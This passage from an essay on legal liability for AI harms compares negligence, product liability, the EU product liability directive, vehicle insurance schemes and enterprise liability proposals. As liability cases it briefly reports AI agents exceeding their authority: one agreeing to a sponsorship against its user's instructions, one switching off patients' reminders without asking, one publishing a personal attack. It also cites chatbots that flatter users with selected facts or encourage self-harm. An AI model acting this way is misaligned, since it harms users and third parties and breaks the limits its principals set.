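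He prefers this to general strict liability because foundation models benefit many people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model does $30 million of good and $10 million of harm, and its developer earns $8 million from it. A developer who had to pay for all the harm would withdraw the model, although society would be $20 million worse off without it. Under negligence law, a developer who took due care could keep it on the market, but the victims would bear the $10 million of harm unless someone else compensated them.

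The malfunction doctrine would probably cover the AI agent that reportedly published a personal attack on a software volunteer. It would not obviously cover a chatbot that misleads someone by selecting true facts, or a diagnostic tool that misses tumours at its advertised error rate. The doctrine helps most when the AI's part in the accident looks wrong by itself, but in many failures of human-AI teams, the AI did roughly what everyone expected.

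Ramakrishnan would also expand the kinds of loss that developers must guard against. Negligence law seldom compensates people for purely financial losses, such as the money Heyneman paid after his agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos. Ramakrishnan would require developers to take care to prevent models from behaving in ways that amount to fraud. He also sees a plausible case for compensating a customer who reasonably relies on a mistaken offer from a business's AI system.

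However, he does not think lawsuits are enough. Liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the harm their models do, and no developer can pay for a catastrophe that would bankrupt it. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

### What can a log show?

Once a log shows where an agent departed from its authorised task, a court still has to decide who pays for the harm. Yao would apply the rules that govern comparable relationships between people.

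If a person controls every step, the AI is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. Someone who hires a contractor is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility for a dangerous method would tend to fall on the developer or deployer. If the AI advises a professional who then acts, the professional must check the advice, but the developer may be liable if the system concealed how uncertain the advice was.

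An agent may also start pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. Yao's example is a chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm when the user asked only for conversation. Yao compares this to what lawyers call a frolic, as when a delivery driver abandons his round to visit a friend. The employer is not vicariously liable if the driver has an accident on the way. Similarly, the user would not be liable for the agent, but the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

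Courts would ask four questions to classify the step that caused the harm. The table applies them to the Davos sponsorship and to the invented clinic whose agent switched off patients' appointment reminders.

| Question | Davos sponsorship | Clinic reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Had a person set an overall goal? | Yes, to get a speaking slot or meetings | Yes, to move the reminders |
| Did a chain of steps connect the goal to the harm? | Yes, sponsorship was a way in | Yes, switching them off prevented duplicates |
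| Did the agent have permission for the step? | Unclear | Probably |
| Did it take a high-risk step without confirmation? | Yes, it agreed to a large payment | Yes, it affected other people |

Neither agent pursued an aim of its own, but according to Yao, both should have asked first. A developer or deployer that let them proceed without asking could be liable, and a user who knowingly gave an agent blanket authority would share the fault.

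Comparing AI agents with human workers explains why the user might escape liability better than it explains why the developer should pay. A victim can sue a careless contractor, or an employee who causes a crash while driving on personal business, but not an AI agent. Yao would instead hold the developer liable by treating the missing safeguard as a fault in the agent's design. That may be good policy, but it does not follow from the rules about contractors and employees.

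Because the companies most likely to be liable also control the logs, Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company with missing or selective records, or require it to prove its case. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme against court decisions and that users may habitually approve every request for confirmation.

A complete log can also show that everyone kept to the authorised task. The clinician who deferred to her tool on rare scans asked it for a reading, received one and accepted it, as the hospital intended. To find the problem, a court would need the results of many such readings, sorted by type of case.

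### The law in late 2026

California's AB 316, which the governor approved in October 2025, bars defendants from using the defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but it does not make anyone liable for an accident that happened without negligence.

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189, which replaces the state's earlier AI act and includes a new rule on dividing responsibility. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was still objecting to the law in July.

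Colorado's new AI law covers technology that materially influences important decisions about consumers. If such a decision leads to a discrimination claim under existing state law, courts must divide responsibility between developer and deployer according to their relative fault. According to Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act*, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as intended. The law doesn't expand existing joint and several liability. It voids some contract terms that shift liability to the other party, which addresses part of the problem raised in *Humans Outside the Loop*.

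A rejected applicant may therefore collect only part of her award if the developer or the deployer is bankrupt. The rule helps little when neither was at fault, because there is no liability to divide, and it does not cover physical injuries, such as those caused by a misdiagnosis.

According to the law firm Alston & Bird, another provision requires deployers to train the people who review automated decisions and make sure that they do not "default" to the system's output. The state attorney general enforces the law, and individuals cannot sue under it directly. Even so, the requirement puts responsibility on the organisation that designs the reviewer's job. It is less certain that training can prevent over-reliance, since doctors trained to use AI have still followed its errors.

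The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement on AI harms largely keeps the position of its earlier draft, according to Mishcon de Reya. Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the statement covers only harm that nobody caused deliberately. The taskforce expects judges to extend existing doctrines step by step, by analogy with earlier cases, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. This position is closer to Herbosch's than to Selbst's.

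The taskforce does not claim that every victim will have someone to sue. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further down the supply chain. Professionals may be liable for using AI negligently or for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have. A clinician could therefore face a claim for ignoring a tool on one scan and for trusting it on the next. She would have a defence in either case if competent colleagues would have done the same, and the patient would then need a claim against the hospital or the developer.

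## Does product liability catch what negligence misses?

A patient who cannot prove that anyone was careless may still have a claim against the developer if its tool was defective. But the court must find a defect, and the AI may have worked as specified even though the team failed.

Under American law, a product is defective if it departs from its own design, if the design itself is too dangerous, or if the maker failed to warn of a risk. A departure from the design, such as a cracked brake disc, makes the manufacturer liable however careful it was. A diagnostic tool that does what its developer intended has no such defect, so an injured patient has to challenge its design or warnings. In *Humans Outside the Loop*, the law professor Charlotte Tschider points out that developers design and build AI in one continuous process of training, testing and tuning. Courts may therefore disagree about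 whether a flaw is in the design or the manufacture, and the rules for the two are very different.

### A display that stops doctors checking

Suppose an AI tool checks chest X-rays for tumours. When it finds none, it shows a green banner reading "Clear" before the doctor looks at the scan, and one click files the report. Out of every 10,000 scans, 100 show a tumour. The tool misses five of these, and doctors working alone miss ten. With the banner showing, doctors catch only one of the tool's five misses, so four patients go undiagnosed.

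One of the four sues. Her lawyer proposes a display that hides the tool's result until doctors have recorded their own reading. An expert predicts that doctors would then catch three of the tool's five misses. But a doctor who has already committed to an answer may also dismiss a correct finding by the tool.

| Arrangement | Tool's misses that get past the doctor | Tool's correct findings that the doctor dismisses | Tumours missed |
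|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | – | – | 10 |
| Green banner | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Doctor reads first, as the expert predicts | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Doctor reads first, but clings to her answer | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A minority of states use the consumer expectations test, under which a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. The patient never saw the banner, but she probably expected a doctor to look at her scan properly. The developer can answer that everybody knows such tools miss some tumours, and that patients are safer with this one than without it. The claim about safety is true of patients as a group, but not of a patient whose tumour the doctor would have found unaided. Some courts would not use the test here. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited it to cases where everyday experience shows how safe a product should be, and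 few people have experience of radiology displays.

Most states weigh risk against utility instead. The patient must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk at a reasonable cost, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Suppose the extra reading costs $3 of a doctor's time per scan, or $30,000 for 10,000 scans, and each missed tumour does $100,000 of harm. The banner is defective if the expert is right and the new display prevents $200,000 of harm, but not if doctors stick to their first answers and the display prevents none. The court compares the banner with the new display, not with having no tool, so a product that cuts missed tumours from ten to four can still be defective.

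The case therefore depends on how doctors behave with a display that may not exist. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 1,100 scans with tumours under each display to distinguish a 4 percent miss rate from a 2 percent one. A trial that used only tumours the tool had missed would need about 20 under each display, but it would not show how many correct findings doctors dismiss. A developer can afford the larger trial, but a patient usually can't. Tschider also doubts that many claimants will know enough about an AI system even to propose an alternative.

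Causation could still defeat the claim. Of the four patients whose tumours went unnoticed, the better display would have saved two. Each of the four therefore has a 50 percent chance of being one of those two, and the law requires more than 50 percent. Unless something distinguishes the scans, all four could lose, even though the developer's display harmed two of them. A lawyer could show a patient's scan to several doctors who don't know the outcome. If most of them spot the tumour, the patient's case becomes much stronger.

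### Is foreseeable over-reliance a defect?

An AI product can be defective if its design causes users to over-rely on it. Courts have long expected manufacturers to allow for predictable mistakes, which is why a factory press has a guard. Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, so a developer can hardly argue that over-reliance was unforeseeable because a radiologist is a trained professional whose job is to check.

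The same behaviour can also have causes outside the product. If the hospital allows 20 seconds per scan, doctors will stop checking however the screen is designed, and the patient's better claim is against the hospital for negligence. Doctors may also check less carefully because the tool is nearly always right. There may be no display that fixes this, and a court will not find a tool defective because it is highly accurate. Without a better design to propose, the patient has no claim under the risk-utility test, just as she had none in negligence.

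The developer must also warn users of risks they would not otherwise know about. It could tell hospitals that doctors catch only one in five of the tool's misses, and a hospital that knew this might keep a second reader. A notice telling doctors to stay alert would probably help much less, since people in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment followed a mistaken AI despite repeated warnings. Courts in many states nevertheless presume that a user would have heeded a proper warning. This makes it easier for a patient whose doctor received no warning to prove their case, but it also encourages developers to add notices that may not protect patients. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a maker generally cannot substitute a warning for a safer design that it could reasonably have adopted.

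### The doctor as a shield

In most American states, the maker of a prescription drug need only warn the doctor, known in law as a learned intermediary, who then decides what the patient should know. The rule also covers many medical devices, and a developer could ask a court to extend it to diagnostic software. The rule makes sense for a drug because the doctor weighs the risks against what she knows about the patient, but it suits the green banner badly because the banner leads her to skip that judgment. The rule also concerns warnings, so it should not defeat a claim that the display was badly designed.

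Tschider makes a broader complaint about developers who put a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in a decision with an algorithm. That person may be there to make the system safer, but may also protect the developer from liability. A manual or contract requires the person to supervise the AI, and when harm follows, the developer blames the person for not supervising it. Tesla's manual, for instance, requires drivers using its Full Self-Driving feature to be ready to act at any moment. Tschider argues that most supervisors cannot meet such terms, because they know little about the system and tend to trust it. If courts accept the defence anyway, developers have less reason to test and monitor their products.

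She would have courts refuse to enforce contracts that shift liability for AI onto an individual, but still allow them between sophisticated organisations. She would also let claimants see the developer's records on less evidence, and add a statute with safety requirements that apply before anyone is hurt.

Tschider's account of the incentives is convincing, but she seems to overstate what contracts can do. A patient has no contract with the developer, so a clause between the developer and the hospital mainly decides which of them ultimately pays. Under the *Restatement*, disclaimers do not bar product liability claims for personal injury against the seller of a new product. Tschider also expected the Tesla lawsuits she discussed to fail, but the bystanders in *Benavides v. Tesla* have since won a verdict, which Tesla is appealing.

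That protection against disclaimers applies only to products, and American courts have not settled whether software is one. Tschider explains that the traditional definition covers tangible things, so a robot's controls might qualify but a program that only displays a diagnosis might not, although American regulators can classify the same program as a medical device. Some courts have moved towards including software. In 2023, a federal court in California was willing to apply product liability to social media, and in 2025 another in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to go ahead. Even so, the National Law Review's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026) described competing views about whether and how liability standards should apply to AI tools. If a court calls the diagnostic tool a service, the patient would have to prove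 negligence.

### Europe's new directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) defines software as a product. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, add that this holds whether the software runs on a device or in the cloud, and that an AI provider counts as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software if nobody develops or supplies it commercially.

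A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's presentation, its foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. The patient does not formally have to propose an alternative design, but the developer will surely ask what it should have done instead.

Two points in the recitals bear directly on over-reliance. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine's user loses concentration. A doctor who trusts a green banner is in a slightly different position, since she may be concentrating hard on the next scan, but a court could easily extend the reasoning to her.

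The European Union's rules on evidence would also help the patient. Once she shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. If she proves the defect and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court presumes the link. All four patients in the example could benefit from that presumption, although the banner harmed only two of them. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, but to rebut the link it would have to show which patients would have gone undiagnosed anyway.

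A court must also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to help human overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on the system. That requirement might become such a rule, but lawmakers have delayed a core part of the Act, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

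The directive does much to stop developers from using a human supervisor's mistake to reduce their own liability, at least when the supervisor is not the victim. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation, so a doctor's failure to check the AI's output would not reduce what the developer pays. Contracts cannot limit this liability either. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was at fault, so the developer may still pay less, or nothing, when the supervisor is the one who gets hurt, as with a driver who trusted an automated car too much.

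Several of the harms described earlier would still fall outside the directive:

- Heyneman's agent in Davos cost him only money, and the directive covers injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial loss.
- A chatbot's user could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but the recitals exclude "information" from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot that selects true facts to please its user is defective software or merely a source of information.
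- A hospital that rushes its doctors is not a manufacturer, unless it developed the tool for its own use or substantially modified it.
- A developer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

The last exception matters most for accidents in which no one was at fault. It might protect a developer whose tool failed on rare scans that nobody had reason to group together, but it would not help the maker of the green banner, because researchers have studied over-reliance for decades.

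### What applies in December 2026?

The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and the previous directive, from 1985, continues to cover older ones. A hospital's existing tool may not stay under the old rules for long, because under the recitals a substantially modified product counts as new, even when the modification comes from a software update or the system's own learning.

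Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. The German parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria's consultation on its draft ended on 12 November, and by 4 December the government had still not put a bill before parliament. A victim generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until national law contains it, so an Austrian patient might have to wait for rights that a German patient already has.

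The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal and formally did so on 6 October 2025, as Touati, Stoliarchuk and colleagues explain in *Responsabilité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle défectueux* (2026). The EU therefore has no general liability regime for AI. Stanciuc reports that in October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough.

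The withdrawn proposal would have done little for victims of accidents that were nobody's fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence and let courts presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, but claimants would still have needed a defendant who was at fault. It would have helped more when someone was careless but the victim could not prove that the carelessness had caused the output, including in claims against a hospital that used an AI system badly.

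### Road accidents that already pay without fault

Some laws impose liability without proof of negligence or a defect. Germany's Road Traffic Act makes the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner, liable when its operation kills or injures someone. The victim can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurer. The main exception is force majeure, and a victim who was partly to blame may receive less. A 2017 amendment doubled the limit on injury compensation to €10 million for accidents caused by a highly or fully automated driving function.

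If the Tempe crash had happened in Germany, Uber would have been liable as the test car's keeper, regardless of whether Vasquez was watching her phone. Herzberg's decision to cross where she did might have reduced the damages. The new EU directive does not affect national liability rules like this one, which rest on something other than a defective product.

In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Act applies only when nobody needs to monitor the car, so it would not cover a Level 2 system like Tesla's Autopilot. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the full system for authorising self-driving vehicles into force in the second half of 2027.

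| Accident in which everyone was careful | German keeper liability | British 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised Level 2 car injures a pedestrian | Pays | Does not apply |
| A car driving itself injures a pedestrian | Pays | Pays |
| A car driving itself injures the person behind the wheel | Does not cover that person | Pays |
| A doctor and an AI tool miss a tumour | Does not apply | Does not apply |

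The British Act thus leaves out the cars in which a person and a machine share the driving most closely. A pedestrian injured by a Level 2 car must still prove negligence or a defect. The Act does cover some failed handoffs, because it includes accidents that an automated vehicle only partly causes. A Level 3 driver who received a late warning could argue that the car caused the crash while it was still driving itself. But the insurer need not pay her if the accident was entirely due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate.

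German law protects the pedestrian in both situations but not the driver, who has to rely on her own insurance or a claim against the manufacturer. Both countries' schemes mostly move disputes about fault and defects to insurers, who can afford experts and will see many similar crashes, while the victim gets paid.

### One rule or several?

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that no single regime will suit every use of AI. They consider it unworkable to treat all AI as a product, to treat all of it as a service under negligence law, or to give all of it the kind of immunity that American internet platforms have for their users' posts. They think negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern different uses or kinds of harm.

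Abraham and Sharkey also think other scholars exaggerate the problem of AI's opacity. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, describes how companies often claim they cannot know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. Abraham and Sharkey answer that a court can judge whether conduct was reasonable or a design defective without looking inside the system. The green banner supports them, because measuring how often doctors catch the tool's misses under different displays doesn't require knowing why the tool overlooked a tumour.

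Their proposal departs from the long trend in American accident law from many special rules towards one general standard of care. Sharkey wrote in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that few approaches to AI held as much promise as product liability. That is compatible with her later view, since product liability can be promising without applying to every case.

There is a strong case for several liability regimes where the accidents differ. When a car hits a pedestrian, there is little doubt about what caused the injury, and drivers already carry insurance, so paying victims without proof of fault is fairly simple. When a tumour is missed, the patient might have been harmed even if it had been found, but a defect test at least focuses on displays that someone could improve. A chatbot's answers raise questions about free speech.

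It is difficult to decide where one liability regime ends and the next begins. The same general-purpose model might help steer a car, read scans and advise a lonely user. A hospital assistant built on it could count as a product when it checks an X-ray for shadows and as a service when it drafts the letter telling the patient that the X-ray was clear. If both outputs contain the same mistake, the patient's lawyer would have to argue about which regime applied before anyone considered what went wrong.

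## What would enterprise liability change?

Enterprise liability makes the business that runs an activity pay for the injuries the activity causes, regardless of fault. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI assistant would only have to connect her injury to the activity. She could skip most of the legal argument, because nobody would have to decide whether the assistant was a product or a service, or what had gone wrong with it.

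The usual model is workers' compensation. In the nineteenth century, an American factory worker who lost a hand had to sue his employer for negligence. He could lose the case if a fellow worker had caused the accident, if he had accepted the danger along with the job, or if he had been slightly careless himself. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents*, Abraham and Rabin (2019) recall how industrial injuries strained the courts until labour and management found a common interest in an administrative system.

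Under workers' compensation, a worker has to show only that the injury arose out of and in the course of the job. The employer or its insurer pays for treatment, part of the lost wages (often two-thirds) and, for many permanent injuries, an amount set by a schedule. In return, the worker generally cannot sue the employer and gets no separate payment for pain and suffering. A worker whose employer was careless may therefore receive less than a jury would have awarded, but workers are also compensated for accidents that were nobody's fault, which a negligence suit would not cover.

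Lawyers also use "enterprise liability" for the joint liability of a whole industry. In *Hall v. du Pont* (1972), children injured by blasting caps could not tell which company had made them. A federal court in New York let their claims proceed against nearly the entire American industry, whose members had allegedly managed safety together through a trade association. That theory helps victims who cannot identify the manufacturer, but a patient with a misread scan usually knows which hospital and tool were involved. Victims must also still show that the industry did something wrong.

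Price and Cohen (2023), in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, use "enterprise liability" in yet another sense. They would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within the hospital system, partly because medical AI performs very differently from place to place and a hospital is well placed to adapt and monitor it. If a developer keeps the necessary information secret, liability would shift to the developer. The proposal would help patients who can prove that someone was careless but can't prove who, though it would not pay for accidents in which everyone was careful.

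### Car makers as one enterprise

In *Machines Without Principals*, Vladeck (2014) made an early proposal for strict liability without fault, but only for a narrow group of accidents. He thinks existing law can handle most failures of driverless cars, including some that nobody can explain. When a product fails often and in the same way, a court can infer that something is wrong with it. For example, Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints about sudden acceleration, and although engineers could not find a specific defect, an Oklahoma jury awarded $3 million in one case. Toyota then moved to settle hundreds of others.

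Vladeck focuses on failures that are rare, inexplicable and impossible to trace to a defect. He imagines a car programmed to avoid hitting people at all costs. A pedestrian darts in front of it, and the car could steer into a brick wall or brake hard. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. The car's mechanical parts worked perfectly, and gentle braking protected its passengers. To win a design claim, the pedestrian would probably have to propose a better design for a system that very few people understand.

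In such cases, Vladeck would have courts hold the car's manufacturer and the makers of its components liable together. Courts already treat closely related companies as a "common enterprise" when they do wrong together, and he would extend that treatment to companies that merely contributed to the same car, even though none of them did anything wrong. Otherwise the manufacturer would probably pay for everything, because it could not recover money from a supplier without evidence of a defective part.

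He gives four reasons for enterprise liability. People injured through no fault of their own should not bear the loss, although his example is a pedestrian who darts into the road and is arguably at fault. The companies can spread the cost through their prices. Everyone saves the expense of litigating a question that has no answer. Companies may also innovate more readily when they can predict their liability. Victims would still sue in court and would keep any existing claims.

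Vladeck's proposal does little for human-AI teams, however. He regards a machine as a tool as long as a person directs it or can override it, and he sees no need to re-examine the law for such machines. Abraham and Rabin also exclude shared control. They would have manufacturers finance a fund that pays for all injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, once these make up 25 percent of the vehicles on the road. They would leave out Level 3 cars, because someone would have to work out whether the automation, the driver or a combination of the two had caused each accident.

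In a 2019 article for the Cato Institute, the law professor Kyle Logue proposed making carmakers pay for crashes involving any new car, whether a human, a computer or both were driving. A victim would have to prove only that the harm arose out of the use of the manufacturer's vehicle. If a handoff between the computer and the driver failed, an injured driver and an injured pedestrian would both qualify, and nobody would need to know who was in control at the moment of impact. In exchange, compensation would probably cover only medical bills, lost income and damaged property.

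### Doctors, hospitals and developers together

*Applying a Common Enterprise Theory of Liability to Clinical AI Systems* (Chan, 2022) proposes treating doctors, hospitals and the makers of clinical AI as one enterprise and holding it strictly liable. Each has different legal duties, and Chan worries that patients will struggle to recover damages when no principle divides responsibility among them. Of these proposals, Chan's comes closest to treating the team as a single unit, as researchers studying joint cognitive systems do.

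A patient could then claim without proving which of the three had made a mistake, or that any of them had. But the doctor would be liable for errors that no reasonable doctor could have caught, and her insurance would have to reflect that. She would also need a way to settle her share of the liability with two organisations that have far more money and information than she does.

### A statute for physical harm

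In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (March 2026), Logue proposes making manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising out of the use of AI, including medical AI. He argues that this is justified when three conditions hold.

The first is that the AI enterprise is the "cheapest deterrable cost avoider", the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost and will respond to the threat of paying for it. In the misread-scan case, the developer can find the tool's weak spots and the hospital can reorganise the clinician's work.

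The second is that consumers are "systematically undeterrable", so making them bear the loss would not lead them to avoid risky products. One reason is that people misjudge risks. Another, which Logue calls the first-party insurance externality, is that their health insurers charge the same premium whether or not they expose themselves to risky AI products. A hospital patient has even less influence than a shopper, because she seldom knows which software read her scan.

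The third condition is that the remaining risk is insurable. Accidents must happen to people more or less independently, so that an insurer can predict the yearly total and a company can include the cost in its price.

Logue sketches a federal statute based on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims and award scheduled benefits for financial and non-financial losses. Victims would lose their state tort claims for injuries the statute covered. He thinks that even without such a statute, courts could move gradually towards enterprise liability where the three conditions hold.

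He rejects enterprise liability for AI that gives financial advice. Suppose an AI adviser puts 100,000 clients into sensible portfolios worth $50,000 each, and the market falls by 30 percent. The clients lose $1.5 billion, even though the advice was good. An insurer cannot use the premiums of lucky clients to pay unlucky ones, because all the clients lose at once. The adviser cannot control the market either, so making the adviser pay would not prevent the loss.

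Logue would instead hold financial advisers to a heightened duty of care and a duty of loyalty, and make them strictly liable for failures of execution. If a client ordered a sale and the system bought, the provider would pay even if it had been careful. Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship in Davos against his instructions. The compensation statute would not cover his loss because it was purely financial, but strict liability might help someone like him if a court treated the agreement as a failure of execution.

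### What would the patient receive?

The example of the clinician and tool that made 62 and 59 errors separately but 69 together shows how much the proposals differ. Suppose they misread the scan of one of the patients with a rare condition, which the clinician would have read correctly without the tool. The mistake costs her $40,000 in treatment and $30,000 in lost earnings, and a jury would add $30,000 for pain and suffering. Logue's statute has no fixed amounts, so the table assumes it pays for all her treatment, two-thirds of her lost earnings and $10,000 for non-financial harm.

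| Rule | Who pays | If everyone was careful | If the clinician was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The careless party or its employer | $0 | $100,000 |
| Vladeck | As under existing law, because the clinician directs the tool | $0 | $100,000 |
| Price and Cohen | The hospital, or a developer that keeps information secret | $0 | $100,000 |
| Chan | The clinician, hospital and developer together | $100,000 | $100,000 |
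| Logue | The hospital and developer | $70,000 | $70,000 |

The last column overstates what the patient receives under negligence. If her lawyer takes a third of the award, she keeps about $67,000 before paying any experts, and she may wait years for it. The statute would leave her slightly better off even though the clinician was careless. But if she were permanently disabled, a jury might award her millions for pain and suffering, while a schedule would probably give her much less.

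Victims would also lose the chance to have a jury punish a company. An ordinary workers' compensation scheme would not allow the $200 million in punitive damages awarded in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Johnson (2021), in *Overhyping Mass Torts for Autonomous Vehicles*, opposes eliminating such lawsuits. He argues that commentators have exaggerated the prospect of mass litigation over automated vehicles, and that these vehicles may distribute their risks unfairly even if they make roads safer overall. Lawsuits also bring out evidence. An agency that does not investigate what went wrong would have had no reason to find out that McGee's Tesla had recorded 23 strikeouts.

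### Was it the AI, the illness or the road?

Even without a fault requirement, a claim would still depend on what caused the harm. In a 2018 Jotwell review of Abraham and Rabin's proposal, Ellen Bublick pointed out that snow, road design and signals from nearby vehicles will still contribute to crashes after automation, so someone would have to decide when to attribute an accident to the vehicle. She saw this as a difficulty with enterprise liability in general, since many products are only one of several causes.

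Logue's test for cars resolves much of this, because a manufacturer would be liable for any harm that arose out of the use of its vehicle, even if the vehicle was not the main cause. If a car skidded on ice and hit a pedestrian, its manufacturer would pay. If two manufacturers' cars collided on the ice, the law would need a rule for dividing the compensation between them, but the victims would not have to wait for that division to be paid.

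Enterprise liability is harder to apply in medicine because the patient was already ill. Suppose prompt treatment cures 80 in 100 patients with a certain tumour, and late treatment cures 60. If a clinician and her tool miss the tumour in 100 patients, 40 will die, but 20 of them would have died anyway. A scheme that compensates all 40 families charges the hospital and developer for twice the deaths they caused. If each family must instead show that the mistake more likely than not caused the death, nobody is compensated, because the probability is exactly half. Paying every family half the full amount would produce the right total, but it would underpay the 20 families whose relatives died because of the mistake and overpay the other 20.

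Vladeck compares his proposal with the American scheme for childhood vaccines, which taxes vaccine sales to compensate children who suffer certain injuries. That scheme also shows how an agency might make causation easier to prove. A table lists injuries with time limits, and officials presume that the vaccine caused a listed injury if it appeared within its limit. An AI scheme could similarly list a tumour that was visible on a scan the tool had marked clear. Patients with unlisted injuries would still have to prove causation, and such claims have often made the vaccine scheme slow and adversarial.

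Even with a perfect test of causation, enterprise liability could penalize safer hospitals if it applied only to AI users. The clinician alone misreads 62 scans, but she and the tool would misread only 24 if she took the rare cases and it took the common ones. Suppose each error does $100,000 of harm and one in ten is negligent. A hospital without AI pays only for negligent errors, about six, or $620,000. A hospital that divides the work well pays for all 24, or $2.4 million, if the scheme covers every misreading that involves the tool. Its bill is almost four times as high even though it misreads 38 fewer scans.

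Charging the hospital only for patients whom the tool made worse off would require someone to establish how the clinician would have read each scan alone. Logue's work suggests it would be better to apply the same rule to the older technology. His 2019 scheme covered human-driven cars, so a safer driverless car would carry a smaller charge than the car it replaced. He also presents his three conditions as a test for any product or service that causes physical harm. If hospitals paid for every misreading, the hospital without AI would owe $6.2 million and would have a strong reason to buy the tool.

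That would be a much larger reform than a law about AI. New Zealand has come close to it since 1974 with a public scheme that compensates people for accidental injuries, including many caused by medical treatment, and bars most lawsuits over them. But levies and general taxes fund the scheme, so a hospital that causes an injury does not pay the compensation itself.

### Paying twice for insurance

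Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, questions whether more compensation is good for victims. Many people already have health insurance. If a hospital's liability insurer also pays for their injuries, they are covered twice for the same loss, and they ultimately pay for both through insurance premiums and higher prices. Geistfeld argues that strict enterprise liability would greatly increase this duplication and could leave people worse off even if it made AI safer.

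Suppose injuries from misread scans cost each patient an average of $100 a year, of which the patient's own insurance covers $70. That insurance costs 10 cents to run for every dollar it pays out, while the hospital's liability insurance costs 40 cents because of lawyers and disputes. Patients eventually pay the hospital's costs through its prices.

| Arrangement | Patient's own premiums | Added to hospital prices | Uncovered loss | Total |
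|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence law, nobody at fault | $77 | $0 | $30 | $107 |
| Both insurers pay in full | $77 | $140 | –$70 | $147 |
| Hospital pays only what the patient's insurance does not | $77 | $42 | $0 | $119 |
| Hospital pays first and the patient's premiums fall | $0 | $140 | $0 | $140 |

The minus sign in the second row means that victims receive $70 more than they lost. Few people would choose to pay $98, including overheads, for that extra $70. The third arrangement is much cheaper, but the hospital bears only $30 of every $100 of harm and so has less reason to prevent it. In the fourth, the hospital bears the full cost, and injuries would have to fall by about 24 percent for patients to break even, ignoring the cost of the precautions.

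Geistfeld's objection therefore depends on how much safer strict liability would make AI and how much it costs to run. An agency that spent 20 cents per dollar instead of 40 would need injuries to fall by only about 11 percent. The averages also understate the value of compensation, because an average uncovered loss of $30 per patient means that a few people lose tens of thousands of dollars.

Logue draws the opposite conclusion from the same health insurance. He thinks the enterprise should pay, because health insurance charges careful and careless people the same and so removes one of the pressures that would otherwise make products safer. But in his Cato Institute article he conceded that health insurers are better than car insurers at controlling wasteful medical spending, and that paying for treatment through car insurance would almost certainly cost more. A legislature could let health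 insurers pay the doctors and then recover the money from the AI enterprise, which would preserve both the spending control and the safety pressure but add paperwork. Geistfeld's view may deserve particular weight because he is the reporter, or lead drafter, for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI.

### Would anyone still be careful?

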